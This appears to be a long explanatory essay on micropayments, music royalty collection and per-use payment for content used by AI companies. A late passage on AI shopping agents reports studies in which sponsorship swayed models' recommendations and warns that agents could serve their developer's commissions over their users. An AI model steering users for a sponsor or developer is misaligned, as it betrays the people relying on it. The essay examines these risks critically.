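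Blendle, which sold articles individually, had signed up 650,000 people in the Netherlands and Germany by early 2016. It gave new users free credits, and about 20% went on to connect a credit card, one of its founders told Nieman Lab (*Testing its pay-per-article model in English, Blendle launches in the United States*, 2016). A year later it had over a million users, but only 150,000 had ever paid for an article, according to Nieman Lab (2023).

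Blendle's problem was how little its paying users spent. The share who paid, 15%, isn't obviously bad for an online service that starts people off with something free. If each of the 150,000 paying users had bought ten articles at 25 cents, they would have spent $375,000, and Blendle would have kept about $112,000. The company stopped selling single articles in the Netherlands in 2019, when its co-founder Alexander Klöpping said that "quarters per article will not make a difference".

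Blendle replaced sales of single articles with a subscription to a daily selection of stories from many publications. Such a bundle ought to earn more than separate sales, but publishers didn't like another company selling subscriptions to their work. The owner of NRC Handelsblad, a leading Dutch newspaper, found that Blendle brought in only as much per year as about 400 of its papers' own subscriptions, when NRC alone had 241,000 subscribers. Blendle didn't own the articles, and each newspaper could do better with a bundle of its own. All the major Dutch newspapers had left by early 2022.

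Blendle's new owner ended the sale of single articles in Germany and the United States in September 2023. Since Blendle's launch, The New York Times had grown from about 760,000 digital subscribers to nearly 10 million, according to Nieman Lab. The Winnipeg Free Press also had little success selling its own articles individually. After three years, it was still earning less than $100,000 a year from these sales, according to Nieman Lab's *Articles tagged micropayments*, though it also learned which readers might be willing to buy more.

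### Small purchases that people do make

Apple's iTunes store opened in 2003 and sold songs for 99 cents each. To save on card fees, Apple combined a customer's purchases into one card charge, made when they reached $20 or 12 hours had passed, according to Jones. Guay puts the store's total sales at 35 billion songs.

People had to decide whether to buy each song, and they could often find a free copy on a file-sharing network. Steve Jobs, who ran Apple, thought people would pay if buying was as easy as copying. Buyers also usually knew the song already. McGrath adds that earlier online music stores had mostly sold subscriptions, and that too many customers refused to pay monthly when they wanted only a few songs. This was an exception to the usual preference for flat fees, but streaming subscriptions have since largely replaced downloads.

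Phone companies had an even easier way to charge, because they could add a purchase to a bill that customers already paid. McGrath cites a forecast that ringtones would bring in 12% of the music industry's revenue in 2006, compared with 8% for songs downloaded to a computer. This fits Odlyzko's 2003 advice that small payments would do best when added to something people already had, such as a mobile phone or a transit card. But an existing bill did not guarantee success. IBM planned a system called MiniPay that would add small web purchases to people's internet bills. *The Nuts and Bolts of Micropayments* reports that IBM never launched it, even though trials in the late 1990s went well.

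App stores later did something similar with the account people use to set up their phones. According to the same survey, purchases inside iPhone apps reportedly earned developers over $10 billion in 2014. Players of the computer game League of Legends spent almost a billion dollars that year on items that mostly cost a few dollars each. They first had to buy the game's own currency in blocks, the smallest of which cost $2 to $10 depending on how they paid. They couldn't get the items anywhere else, because the company that runs the game controls what exists in it.

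The successful system most like selling articles is Qidian, a Chinese fiction website. Since 2003, it has let people read the first part of a serial for free and charged for later chapters by length. The price is a few hundredths of a yuan per thousand characters, so a chapter costs one or two U.S. cents. Readers pay from a balance they top up with larger sums, and they can choose to buy new chapters automatically. Millions of people have paid this way, even though pirated copies are easy to find.

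This seems to contradict the claim that nobody will pay a cent or two for something to read. But a reader who has just finished chapter 200 knows fairly well what chapter 201 will be like and badly wants to know what happens. Newspaper readers are rarely in that position. Even in this market, free apps funded by advertising have since attracted huge audiences.

### Small purchases that software makes

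Advertisers make enormous numbers of small payments without considering each one. An advertiser gives Google a total budget and the most it will pay for a click. Google's software decides which ads to show and bills the advertiser later. The advertiser can also estimate what a click is worth: if one click in 50 leads to a sale that earns $20, it can afford to pay up to 40 cents per click. Google passes part of the money on to the websites that show the ads, often in very small amounts per click. An industry analyst told Mitchell that this kind of advertising had made it pointless to charge readers for anything priced below 75 cents.

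Cloud computing, in which companies rent computers and storage over the internet, involves smaller charges still. Amazon began selling it by usage in 2006. One of its services now costs 20 cents per million requests, plus a charge for computing time. An engineer decides once to build a program on the service, the program makes the requests, and the company gets a monthly bill it can compare with what the program earns. Amazon's cloud business took in more than $100 billion in 2024. But its customers don't like unpredictable bills, and many large ones commit in advance to spending a certain amount in exchange for a discount.

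### Which explanations hold up?

Combining small charges into larger payments seems nearly essential, because every lasting system does it in some form. But it isn't enough, since Peppercoin, Flattr and Coil also did it and still failed.

Sparing people a decision about each item matters more as prices fall, though it wasn't enough to make Coil succeed and isn't necessary at 99 cents. In the cases here, people chose songs and game items themselves, relied partly on habit and automatic purchases at a cent or two per chapter, and left the decisions to software for cloud requests that cost a tiny fraction of a cent. Advertisers also leave individual purchases to software, even though a click can cost far more than a chapter, because there are too many clicks to consider one by one. Payments for a single use of a document by an AI system would often be both tiny and numerous, so advertising and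 cloud computing are closer models than iTunes.

It helps a great deal if people can pay through an account they already use, but a company can also get them to open a new one if they want the product enough, as Amazon did with cloud computing. In most of the systems that succeeded, buyers could judge an item's value. Blendle's refunds gave readers some protection against bad articles, but readers still lost the time they spent on them.

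The absence of a free substitute fits worst as an explanation, because both iTunes and Qidian competed with piracy. It works better if it requires only that buyers get something by paying that they wouldn't get otherwise. For iTunes, this was partly convenience. Flattr's users got nothing extra except the satisfaction of supporting someone.

These conclusions rest on few cases, and failed start-ups are particularly weak evidence because most start-ups fail whatever they sell. Suppose each of the seven failures and retreats here (DigiCash, MilliCent, BitPass, Peppercoin, Flattr, Blendle and Coil) had a one in ten chance of success, for reasons unrelated to small payments. All seven would still have failed nearly half the time, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. The successes are also a biased sample, because people remember them because they succeeded, and several belonged to companies that were already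 large. Details such as how many Blendle users ever paid, or what Peppercoin changed after its launch, are more informative than a company's closure.

| Condition | Cases that support it | Cases that fit badly |
|---|---|---|
| One larger payment covers many small charges | All the lasting systems | Peppercoin, Flattr and Coil did this and still failed |
| Software makes the purchases when there are too many to consider one by one | Advertising clicks, cloud computing | Coil and the later version of Flattr automated their payments too |
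| Buyers already have the account, or want it for another reason | Octopus, ringtones, app stores | MiniPay never launched |
| Buyers can judge what an item is worth to them | Songs, serial fiction, advertising clicks | Blendle offered refunds, with limited success |
| Paying gets buyers something they wouldn't get for free | Game items, cloud computing | iTunes and Qidian succeeded despite piracy |

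## How do music collecting societies pay for billions of small uses?

Music collecting societies handle payments as small as any in the failed micropayment systems of the 1990s. ASCAP, an American society for songwriters and music publishers, told the U.S. Copyright Office in its *Comments of the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers* (2025) that it tracks trillions of performances a year. It paid out $1.76 billion in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ASCAP paid out a record $1.76bn to songwriters and publishers in 2025*. Even if "trillions" means only two trillion, the average is less than a tenth of a cent per performance. Societies can pay such small sums because the businesses that play music don't buy each play separately.

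### Why songwriters formed societies

American songwriters had a legal right to charge for public performances before they had any practical way to use it. One songwriter couldn't visit every restaurant and dance hall to hear what the band was playing. A restaurant owner who wanted to obey the law would have had to find out who owned every song. If 1,000 venues play songs by 1,000 songwriters, separate licences could require a million agreements, while 2,000 are enough if they all deal with one society.

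French composers founded the first music collecting society, SACEM, in 1851. ASCAP followed in 1914, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Some restaurants refused to pay it, arguing that they charged for food and gave the music away. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1917, in a case brought by Victor Herbert, a composer and ASCAP founder.

ASCAP sells a blanket licence, which lets a business play any song in the society's catalogue as often as it likes for one fee. The catalogue now has over 20 million works, and the licence also covers songs that members write while it is in force. Once every few years, a station decides whether to buy the licence, and it pays nothing extra per play, so it avoids nearly all of the effort that Szabo thought would make small payments fail. The licence is also a very large bundle of the kind that Bakos and Brynjolfsson found profitable.

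Unlike the newspapers that left Blendle, most songwriters have little to lose by pooling their work, because a radio station can't fill a day with one writer's fifty songs.

### From a station's fee to a songwriter

The fee is usually a share of the station's revenue, and a society negotiates the rate with a committee representing the stations. ASCAP's current radio rate is confidential, but Radio Ink's *ASCAP Posts Record Results For 2025 After RMLC Settlement* gives the rate of its largest rival, BMI, as 2.20% from 2026. At that rate, ignoring deductions, a station that takes in $5 million a year would pay $110,000. The fee doesn't depend on which songs the station plays.

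The society then has to find out what the station played. ASCAP counts every play, which it calls a census, where this costs a small enough percentage of the fees. Elsewhere it takes a sample covering different regions, times of day and kinds of station. Sampling has the same drawback for small earners as Peppercoin's random payments. If a society monitored one hour in 100, it would have about a 60% chance of missing every play of a song that aired 50 times in a year, since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.61. If it heard the song once, it would credit the song with 100 plays.

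ASCAP often considers even a sample of the music played in bars, shops and gyms too expensive, so it divides their fees using plays elsewhere as a proxy. According to HowStuffWorks, ASCAP assumes restaurants and bars play songs about as often as local radio and television stations do.

The society then matches each reported play to a song in its database. ASCAP pays only if a member has registered the song, a licence covers the performance, someone has reported it and the report matches the registration. Software does most of the matching, and staff examine some of the plays it cannot match, such as one reported under a misspelled title.

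ASCAP then turns plays into credits. In the older formula that HowStuffWorks describes, the credits for a play depend on how the station used the music, the size of the station and the time of day, with a bonus for hits. Suppose ASCAP ignored those weights and divided the $110,000 only among the songs on that station. It would keep about 10% for its costs, leaving $99,000. If the station played ASCAP songs 50,000 times, each play would earn $1.98. Half would go to the publisher and half to the writers, so two co-writers would get about 50 cents each. ASCAP would normally pay them about six months after the end of the quarter in which the station played the song.

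### Streaming and the pro rata pool

A song and a recording of it are separate works with separate owners, and each stream uses both. A service such as Spotify pays record labels for the recordings under negotiated contracts. It pays ASCAP, BMI and similar societies for the right to perform the songs. In the United States, it also owes "mechanical" royalties for copying the songs.

Since 2021, the Mechanical Licensing Collective, or MLC, has collected most of these mechanical royalties. The MLC's blanket licence, which Congress created in 2018, is compulsory, so songwriters can't refuse it. A panel of judges called the Copyright Royalty Board sets the price. The main rate is about 15% of a service's revenue, less what the service pays for performances, though minimums apply.

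Another society, SoundExchange, collects royalties for recordings played on online and satellite radio, mostly under a different compulsory licence. SoundExchange's *Unaudited Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives an example of how it divides the money. If $100 of a service's payments remains after costs, and the service played 10,000 recordings equally often, each recording earns one cent.

This is a pro rata pool. If *P* is the money to divide, *n* is the number of plays a work received and *N* is the number of plays of all works, the work earns

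*P* × *n* / *N*.

SoundExchange must then split each payment by shares set in law. The recording's owner, often a label, gets 50%, the featured artists get 45%, and two funds for session musicians and singers get the remaining 5%. A band of four would normally divide its 45% equally, so each member would get 11.25% of the total. SoundExchange pays artists directly and sets money aside for those who never signed up. Under an ordinary record contract, the label collects everything and pays the artist whatever the contract says. The law can therefore direct payment to contributors who don't own the rights.

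### Whose subscription pays for which song?

Pro rata division can send a subscriber's money to artists that subscriber never plays. Suppose a service has two subscribers who each pay $10, and it keeps none of the money. One plays artist X 90 times and the other plays artist Y 10 times. The pool is $20 and there are 100 plays, so X gets $20 × 90/100 = $18 and Y gets $2. Y's only listener pays $10, and $8 of it goes to X.

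User-centric division divides each subscriber's fee separately, among the artists that subscriber played. X and Y then get $10 each. An artist's total is the sum, over all subscribers, of

subscriber's fee × subscriber's plays of the artist / all of that subscriber's plays.

The two methods give the same result if everyone pays the same fee and listens the same amount. Otherwise, user-centric division moves money from artists with heavy listeners to artists with light listeners. Whether this is fairer depends on what the money is for. Pro rata division pays 20 cents for every play, while user-centric division pays $1 for a play of Y and 11 cents for a play of X, although the service delivered the same thing each time. The value of a click on Flattr varied in the same way.

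SoundCloud began using a user-centric method for independent artists in 2021, but the largest services still mostly use some version of pro rata. User-centric division requires a record of what each paying customer used. Streaming services have one, but a radio station can't know who was listening to which song.

### Fake listeners and minimum counts

Pro rata division makes fake listeners profitable. Suppose a fraudster opens a third account in the example, pays $10 and has software play their own track, Z, 900 times. The pool is now $30 and there are 1,000 plays. Z gets $27, X gets $2.70 and Y gets 30 cents. The fraudster makes a $17 profit at the real artists' expense. With user-centric division, the fraudster would only get their $10 back, and X and Y would lose nothing. But a fraudster who hijacked other people's accounts could still profit.

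In 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged a musician from North Carolina with using fake accounts to take more than $10 million in streaming royalties. They quoted his 2017 estimate that 1,040 accounts could each play 636 songs a day. At half a cent per stream, that comes to about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year. Prosecutors said he later used hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs so that no song would get enough plays to attract attention.

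The MLC's *Annual Report 2025* describes checks for unusual patterns at every stage, from song registration to payment. The MLC also works with Beatdapp, a company that detects streaming fraud, and checks for people who claim royalties on songs that belong to others. The report doesn't include the amount of fraud found, so it is hard to judge how well the checks work.

Since 2024, Spotify has also required a track to have at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months before its recording earns royalties. Spotify said tens of millions of tracks fell below this minimum. Together they accounted for about 0.5% of the royalty pool, and each earned an average of three cents a month. It argued that this money often never reached the artists, because the companies that upload their music charge fees and won't pay out tiny balances. The money now goes to tracks that meet the minimum.

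This is a sensible way to save on processing if each artist has only a few such tracks. At a typical rate of about a third of a cent per stream, 999 streams are worth around $3. But an artist with 500 tracks that each got 900 streams would lose about $1,500 a year, which is worth the cost of a bank transfer. Applying a minimum to each artist's total instead would save nearly as much on payments without withholding sums this large. However, it might be easier to abuse, since a fraudster could combine small amounts from many tracks.

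The 1,000-stream minimum would not have stopped the scheme that prosecutors described. About 661,000 streams a day is 241 million a year, or roughly 24,000 per song when spread over 10,000 songs.

### What the societies collect and what they cost

The table shows five societies' results for 2025. ASCAP's come from Music Business Worldwide and MusicRow's *ASCAP Posts Record Breaking $1.945 Billion in Revenue* (2026). The British society's come from PRS for Music's *Strategic Report for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* and RadioToday's *PRS payouts rise as more music earns royalties* (2026). The German society GEMA's come from its announcement of its 2025 results and its fact sheet *Growth and economic stability*.

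| Society | Collected | Paid out or available to pay | Cost ratio | Members | Works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCAP | $1.945 billion | $1.759 billion | 10% | 1.1 million | Over 20 million in the catalogue |
| PRS for Music | £1.24 billion | £1.07 billion | 8% | Over 190,000 | 7.8 million earned royalties |
| GEMA | €1.34 billion | €1.15 billion | 14.1% | 103,094 | — |
| SoundExchange | $1.052 billion | $992 million | 6.3% | Over 800,000 creators | — |
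| The MLC | $943.5 million | $758.4 million | About 4.7% | Over 74,000 | Over 52 million in the database |

The MLC's figures cover music streamed or downloaded in 2025 and include some royalties that services pay under separate agreements with publishers. Its ratio is $43.9 million in spending divided by $943.5 million. The streaming services pay this cost, so the MLC doesn't deduct it from royalties.

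The other ratios aren't fully comparable either. SoundExchange's total expenses were $88 million, or 8.4% of what it collected, but its official "operating administrative rate" was 6.3%, compared with 4.3% in 2023. Societies also pay out money some time after they collect it, so PRS can have costs of 8% and still pay out only 86% of a year's income.

Even 14% is cheap for payments this small. A 25-cent card fee would be 250 times the value of a tenth-of-a-cent performance. Societies avoid such fees by collecting large sums from businesses and paying each member's total earnings in one transfer.

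Averages give a poor idea of what a typical songwriter earns. PRS's £1.07 billion comes to about £137 for each work that earned anything, but a few hits must account for much of it. The 4,541 PRS writers who received their first payment in 2025 shared £1.96 million, or about £430 each. Streaming income is also unequal. On Spotify, tens of millions of the least-played tracks share 0.5% of the money. Much of this concentration comes from what people choose to play, and user-centric division would only partly change it. Accurate metering doesn't ensure that most contributors earn a meaningful amount.

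### Money without an owner

A streaming service reports which recordings people played, but the MLC has to pay the owners of the songs. Recordings and songs have separate identifying codes, which may not be linked. A musician can release a recording without registering the song. The money for its streams then becomes unmatched royalties, which the MLC has collected but can't connect to a registered work.

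Before 2021, each streaming service had to find the owners itself. By then, 21 services held about $427 million in mechanical royalties that they had been unable to pay, some dating back to 2007. They transferred this money to the MLC, and the total later fell to $397 million after the Copyright Royalty Board settled the rates for some of those years. As the MLC's *Ex Parte Meeting Summary* (2025) points out, the law allowed a service to transfer the money only after it had made "good-faith, commercially reasonable efforts" to find the owners. By June 2026, the MLC had nevertheless matched and paid out $236.6 million, or 59.6%, leaving about $160 million without a recipient. This suggests that many of the owners could be found, and that a shared database works better than 21 separate searches.

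The MLC also matches more of the newer royalties over time. For music streamed in 2021, it initially matched 83.1% of the money, and by March 2026 it had matched 93.9%. Each month it checks the unmatched plays against its database again, including songs that members have registered since the last check. Songwriters can also search its list of unmatched recordings for their own work. In 2025, the MLC tracked down more than 220 owners who had never registered and paid them nearly $4 million, an average of about $18,000 each.

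A match doesn't always lead to a payment. The MLC's *2025 Annual Royalty Recap* reports that it was holding $614.9 million in February 2026, apart from the older money the services had turned over. Of this, $328.2 million was unmatched. Another $260.5 million was "unclaimed", meaning the MLC had identified the song but nobody had claimed some share of it, as happens when one co-writer registers a share and another doesn't. The remaining $26.2 million was on hold, mostly because of disputes and other legal problems. In all, the MLC had yet to pay out nearly 15% of the royalties it had processed since 2021.

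By law, the MLC must keep trying to find the owners of this money for at least three years and eventually divide what is left among the owners it has found. The MLC's *Market Share Distributions* sets out a plan to start in April 2027 with royalties from January 2021. The MLC will divide each service's leftover money for a month in proportion to what songs earned from that service that month. If $1,000 is left over and a song earned 2% of the royalties that the MLC did pay, the song's owners get another $20.

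Most of that $20 probably belongs to someone else. Billboard notes that the major publishers have the largest market shares and the best systems for getting their songs matched. The leftover money therefore probably belongs disproportionately to small publishers and independent songwriters, while the largest payments go to the majors. The Songwriters Guild of America's *U.S. Copyright Office Hands Music Creators a Victory* objected that songwriters would also lose the right to claim what they were owed. The Copyright Office recommended waiting at least five years before the first payout, and the MLC's schedule allows just over six.

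SoundExchange has a different rule. After three years, it may use royalties it can't deliver to cover its own costs, which slightly raises what everyone else is paid. Neither rule pays the missing owners. Both benefit the people already in the database, who therefore have little financial reason to want the missing owners found.

### Small venues, slow payments and unclear catalogues

Proxies can also move money from obscure songwriters to famous ones. If a bar's band plays its own songs and ASCAP divides the bar's fee according to radio plays, the fee goes to people whose songs are on the radio. The U.S. Copyright Office (2025) summarised complaints about this in a letter to Congress. A group representing independent venues claimed that performers had written 94% of the songs they played in small venues, and that many of these performers belonged to no society. The group cited an unpublished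 study, and its members would benefit from lower fees, but the basic complaint is plausible.

An older Techdirt article, *How ASCAP Takes Money From Successful Indie Artists*, argued that ASCAP paid concert royalties only for the 200 highest-earning tours. ASCAP's 2025 filing describes a broader survey that includes festivals, large venues and opening acts. Members can also report performances elsewhere through a service called OnStage, which helps those who take the time to do so. PRS relies on similar reports and received more than 231,000 setlists in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *The UK’s PRS for Music paid out $1.41B to songwriters*.

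Payments can take years when the price is in dispute. The Copyright Royalty Board didn't finalise the mechanical rates for 2018 to 2022 until August 2023. In the meantime, the MLC paid songwriters at older rates, and it began distributing the difference for 2021 and 2022 in September 2024. A songwriter could wait more than three years for part of the payment for a stream. Ordinary payments are getting faster, and PRS moved to monthly payments for online streaming in 2025.

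It can also be hard to find out what a society is selling or how it divides the money. ASCAP publishes its distribution rules, but a newer society, Global Music Rights, discloses its terms only to members. BMI told the Copyright Office that it couldn't find reliable information on which songs two recent entrants, AllTrack and Pro Music Rights, represent. AllTrack replied that anyone can search its catalogue. ASCAP and BMI have built a joint database, Songview, which covers over 28 million works, and two other societies have agreed to join it. Broadcasters complain that, under Songview's disclaimer, they still can't legally rely on it.

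### The problem of a single price

Songwriters who sell through a society stop competing on price, and competitors who agree on a price usually break antitrust law. Without a society, a station choosing between two similar songs might play the cheaper one, so songwriters would have a reason to charge less. Under a blanket licence, both songs cost the station nothing extra. A society that controls most popular music could also charge very high fees, since few stations could manage without it.

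The Justice Department sued, and in 1941 ASCAP accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court supervises. BMI accepted one as well. ASCAP's decree, which the court amended in 1950 and 2001, requires it to license any business that asks and to let members license their songs directly. If ASCAP and a business can't agree on a fee, either can ask a federal court in New York, known as the rate court, to set a reasonable one. The business can play the music during the case, so ASCAP can't force it to accept a high price by withholding the music.

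In 1969, the television network CBS asked ASCAP and BMI for a licence that charged by actual use. It later sued, arguing that the single fee for a blanket licence was illegal price-fixing. An appeals court agreed, but in *BMI v. CBS* (1979) the Supreme Court ruled that the blanket licence was not automatically illegal, and that courts had to weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. The Court reasoned that immediate access to millions of songs was a different product from any one song, that no individual songwriter could offer it, and that someone had to set its price. Songwriters could also still license their songs separately. The appeals court then upheld the blanket licence because CBS hadn't shown that buying rights directly was impractical.

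The benefits counted in the ruling because there were so many works and users, and because direct licensing remained possible. It therefore doesn't allow copyright owners to set prices together whenever it is convenient. A few large publishers that could easily negotiate separately would have a much weaker defence.

The decrees cover only ASCAP and BMI, so newer societies can refuse a licence or demand more without going to the rate court. More societies don't necessarily make music cheaper, because a station can't substitute one society's licence for another's. If a song has co-writers in four societies, a station generally needs a licence from all four. The committee that negotiates for television stations told the Copyright Office that a fourth society had raised stations' total cost without adding to their coverage. ASCAP attributed much of the increase to users finally paying market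 value for some songs. Both could be right, since songwriters may gain from a choice of societies even if stations pay more.

### What the system depends on

The societies need an event that someone can count. A radio play starts and ends at a definite time, and two listeners would agree on what they heard. Where counting is too expensive, as in bars, the societies use proxies, and the payments become much less accurate. Venable's *Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026), a law firm's commentary on AI and music, describes the industry's samples and proxies as "imperfect but workable" and suggests that payments for AI's use of music need only meet a similar standard.

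This comparison is fair for retrieval, but less so for influence on a model's output. A society can correct a bad sample of radio plays by listening to more radio. If a method of estimating influence is biased, applying it to more outputs will repeat the error, and nobody has a true count to check the estimates against.

The societies also need a register that connects each work to its owners. The MLC has one of the largest in the world, and its members have strong reasons to keep it accurate, but nearly 15% of the money still hasn't reached anyone. Songs are relatively easy to match to their owners because they have titles, and many have standard codes and professional publishers, while most web pages in a training collection have none of these.

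It helps that most of the money comes from a few large payers. Only 63 services used the MLC's blanket licence in March 2026. These services already log every stream, and the MLC can take away their licence if they don't pay, as it did with Napster. ASCAP also collects from tens of thousands of bars and restaurants, and it says their fees are too small to justify tracking what they play. AI training is more like streaming in this respect, since a few companies train most of the largest models. Some collecting societies have already begun licensing these companies.

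Finally, someone must have a legal duty to pay. American AM and FM stations pay songwriters for every song they broadcast, but copyright law gives performers and labels no right to payment for the recording. Online radio stations must pay for recordings, and SoundExchange collects about a billion dollars a year, mostly from online and satellite radio. AM and FM stations generally pay performers nothing, even though the recordings they play are just as easy to identify and count, and the stations already report them.

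## Does the objection hold when the buyer is an AI company?

Szabo wrote in 1999 that mental costs would outweigh other concerns at micropayment prices "in almost all retail markets", but an AI company that buys articles by the million isn't a retail customer. Its software makes the purchases, and many of its chatbot's users pay a flat monthly fee. Those subscribers never see a charge for an article, so they don't have to decide whether each one is worth the price.

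### What happens to the three costs

An AI company spends almost no effort deciding on each purchase. An engineer writes a rule, such as paying up to half a cent for a news article less than a day old, and software applies it. If the rule takes $4,000 worth of work and covers ten million purchases, that work adds 0.04 cents to each one. A reader who earns $18 an hour and thinks for four seconds before buying spends two cents' worth of time. Bitcoin Magazine similarly argues that companies paying for software by the request judge their usage by what it earns them.

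Judging quality takes an AI company less effort than it takes a person. Neither can read a page before paying for it, but a company that buys 10,000 articles from one site can measure how often they improved its answers and then set a maximum price for that site, as advertisers do for clicks. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026), which models the effect of AI search on the sites it draws from, argues that a price per crawl sorts good content from bad only if the buyer can credibly estimate what the content adds and refuses to pay more. Such estimates are much harder to make for training. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) consider the criticism that a single work adds almost nothing to a model. A company may know roughly what a collection is worth but be unable to price any one item.

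Uncertainty about spending shrinks less. A chatbot subscription is the kind of insurance Szabo described, with the AI company bearing the risk that a subscriber asks far more questions than average. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each question costs the company one cent in article charges. The articles cost $3 for a subscriber who asks 300 questions a month and $30 for one who asks 3,000, so the company loses money on the second subscriber even before paying for computing.

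Companies that buy AI services by usage already have this problem. Rogelberg's *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (2026) reports that Uber spent its AI budget for the year in the first few months. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) later reported that weekly requests by Uber's AI agents had grown 9.4 times since February, while total AI spending had been stable since April. In May, the market research firm IDC (2026) surveyed more than 1,400 technology managers, who reported that the difficulty of budgeting for usage-based charges was their biggest barrier in evaluating AI vendors' prices. Companies evidently dislike open-ended bills too, though they have staff to deal with them.

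An AI company can also pass the uncertainty on to its customers. PYMNTS's *Rising AI Adoption Is Driving Up Enterprise Costs* reports that Anthropic moved enterprise customers from a per-user price that included a set amount of usage to a flat fee per user plus a charge for the computing they use. A company that bills this way could add article charges to the same invoice.

### The contributor's side of the bill

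Per-use payment makes more work for contributors than a single upfront fee does. They must choose a price or other terms, read statements and decide whether to believe them.

Software can help sellers set prices. Archer, Ghili and Haghpanah (2026), in *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI*, took 8,939 articles from the German technology site HardwareLuxx and simulated AI crawlers that would buy an article if the price was low enough. On a test set of 1,729 articles, one price for everything brought in $160, and separate prices for the site's own eight categories brought in $189. A program earned $264 by experimenting with prices and using a language model to look for what the valuable articles had in common. It learned, for instance, to charge more for reviews that mentioned high-end graphics cards.

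No AI company bought anything in this test. The researchers assumed an article was worth 0.4 cents for each view it had received from AI crawlers while it was free, but real buyers might be willing to pay much less. The program also learned from about 65,000 simulated purchase decisions, nine per article. A blogger with 50 posts would supply only 450 decisions, so small contributors would probably have to pool their sales data or accept someone else's price.

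The writer's payment statement is a harder problem. Suppose a writer has 200 articles, and 25 AI services each use every article ten times a month at 0.02 cents per use. The writer is owed $10 for the month. An itemised statement would have 5,000 lines, one for each article and service. At five seconds a line, reading it would take nearly seven hours, worth about $125 to a writer who could earn $18 an hour instead. A statement with only the total would be quick to read but wouldn't show which services used which articles.

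An AI company that pays per use often keeps the count itself and might underpay. This reverses Szabo's dilemma of the bill, in which an electricity company keeps the meter and might overcharge. If every service left out a fifth of its uses, a writer owed $10 a month would lose $2, too little to be worth investigating. A million such writers would lose $24 million a year.

Szabo thought a program for checking electricity bills could be worth developing if it caught enough errors for enough people. It would be fairly simple, because units of electricity are identical and there are few pricing rules. A similar program could check that an AI company had multiplied its counts by the right prices, but not that the counts were right. A website can check crawl counts against its server log, but an auditor checking training or retrieval counts would need a contract or law that gives access to the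 developer's records. For payments based on influence, the auditor would also have to assess how the influence was estimated.

Only a group of writers could afford these audits. If auditing each of the 25 services cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $5 million. A million writers sharing that cost would each pay $5 to recover $24. With only 10,000 writers, each would pay $500, so they would lose less by accepting the undercount.

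Online radio has a cruder solution for small accounts. The Copyright Royalty Judges' *Determination of Rates and Terms*, which set American rates for 2016 to 2020, describes an earlier rule for educational stations with up to 55,000 listener-hours a month, or about 75 people listening around the clock. These stations could pay a $100 fee instead of reporting what they played, and the fee helped SoundExchange pay for substitute data. Somewhat larger stations could report a sample. Both options reduce the counting but have the same drawbacks as ASCAP's samples and proxies.

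### Can people trust an agent with their money?

Szabo considered whether "intelligent agents", programs that shop for a person, could remove the effort of deciding. He doubted it because someone other than the customer programs the agent, so the customer can't easily tell whose interests it serves. Finding out may be as hard as reading the full statement of charges. Customers also had no simple way to tell an agent what they wanted.

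He noted that a flat fee limits the harm when someone delegates a purchase. An agent with a subscription can waste the supplier's resources but can't increase the customer's bill. A prepaid balance, like a phone card's, also caps the loss, though the agent could still spend all of it badly.

These doubts hardly apply to an AI company's own crawler, since the company both writes the program and pays the bill. They matter when an agent spends its user's money, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed in a 2026 interview reported in GXpress' *Micropayments ‘could be the way for news publishers’* (2026). His example, quoted in *Why micropayments can't save news*, was an agent that pays 17 cents to read and summarise an article, which the user could read in full for $1. At 17 cents each, 20 articles a day would cost $102 a month, the kind of bill that made telephone customers prefer flat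 rates. *Why micropayments can't save news* also objects that a few AI companies would decide which sources everyone's agents trust.

Agents have become much better at working out what people want. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents with budgets of $100 then traded the employees' real belongings without consulting them again. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees were broadly satisfied, although one agent bought its owner a snowboard he already had.

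The experiment is less reassuring about whether people can check an agent's work. In parallel markets, Anthropic secretly gave some people a weaker model. On average, the stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. Yet participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred the stronger one's results and 11 the weaker one's, which is not far from what chance would produce. The participants were colleagues trading household goods. Strangers with more at stake might check more carefully, but they would have less to compare.

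Other tests show that agents have habits a seller can exploit. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, two models always accepted the first offer they received under some conditions. Newer models may be less prone to this. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a more general danger, which is that shopping platforms and sellers can each learn to profit from the biases that copies of an agent share, without making any agreement.

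The evidence on whose interests agents serve is mixed. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) found that a general-purpose assistant makes a poor salesperson because it acts more like the buyer's adviser, such as by showing alternatives. That is better than Szabo feared. But *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models and found that sponsorship could influence their recommendations. A short request from the user removed the effect in every model, except for harmful products, but this helps only users who know to make the request.

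Companies could do more to let outsiders check whether their agents serve customers well. *TourMart* (2026), which studies AI travel agents that earn commissions, points out that platforms measure whether a customer booked, but a booking doesn't show whether the agent found a better trip or a more profitable one. None of the platforms publishes a measure of whether its recommendations leave customers better off. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that correcting a system's behaviour doesn't remove a conflict of interest if the developer still has the same incentive. An AI company that took a commission on articles, or had its own deal with one publisher, would have such a conflict whenever its agent chose what to read.

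For articles costing a few cents, a monthly limit may be enough to prevent overspending. It doesn't protect users against an agent that stays within budget but buys the wrong things, and Szabo's doubt still applies to that problem.

### How a charge per answer affects the choice of sources

An AI company often has several sources that could support an answer, so charging for one gives it a reason to use another. Suppose that in one month a publisher's articles could help with a million questions. For 400,000 of them, the answer is worth one cent more to the company with an article than with the best free source. For the other 600,000, it is worth only 0.2 cents more. The publisher could charge 0.8 cents for each answer that uses an article, or $3,200 for a month of unlimited use.

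| | 0.8 cents per answer | Lump sum of $3,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that use the articles | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Publisher receives | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| Company's gain after paying | $800 | $2,000 |
| Publisher receives if questions double | $6,400 | $3,200 |

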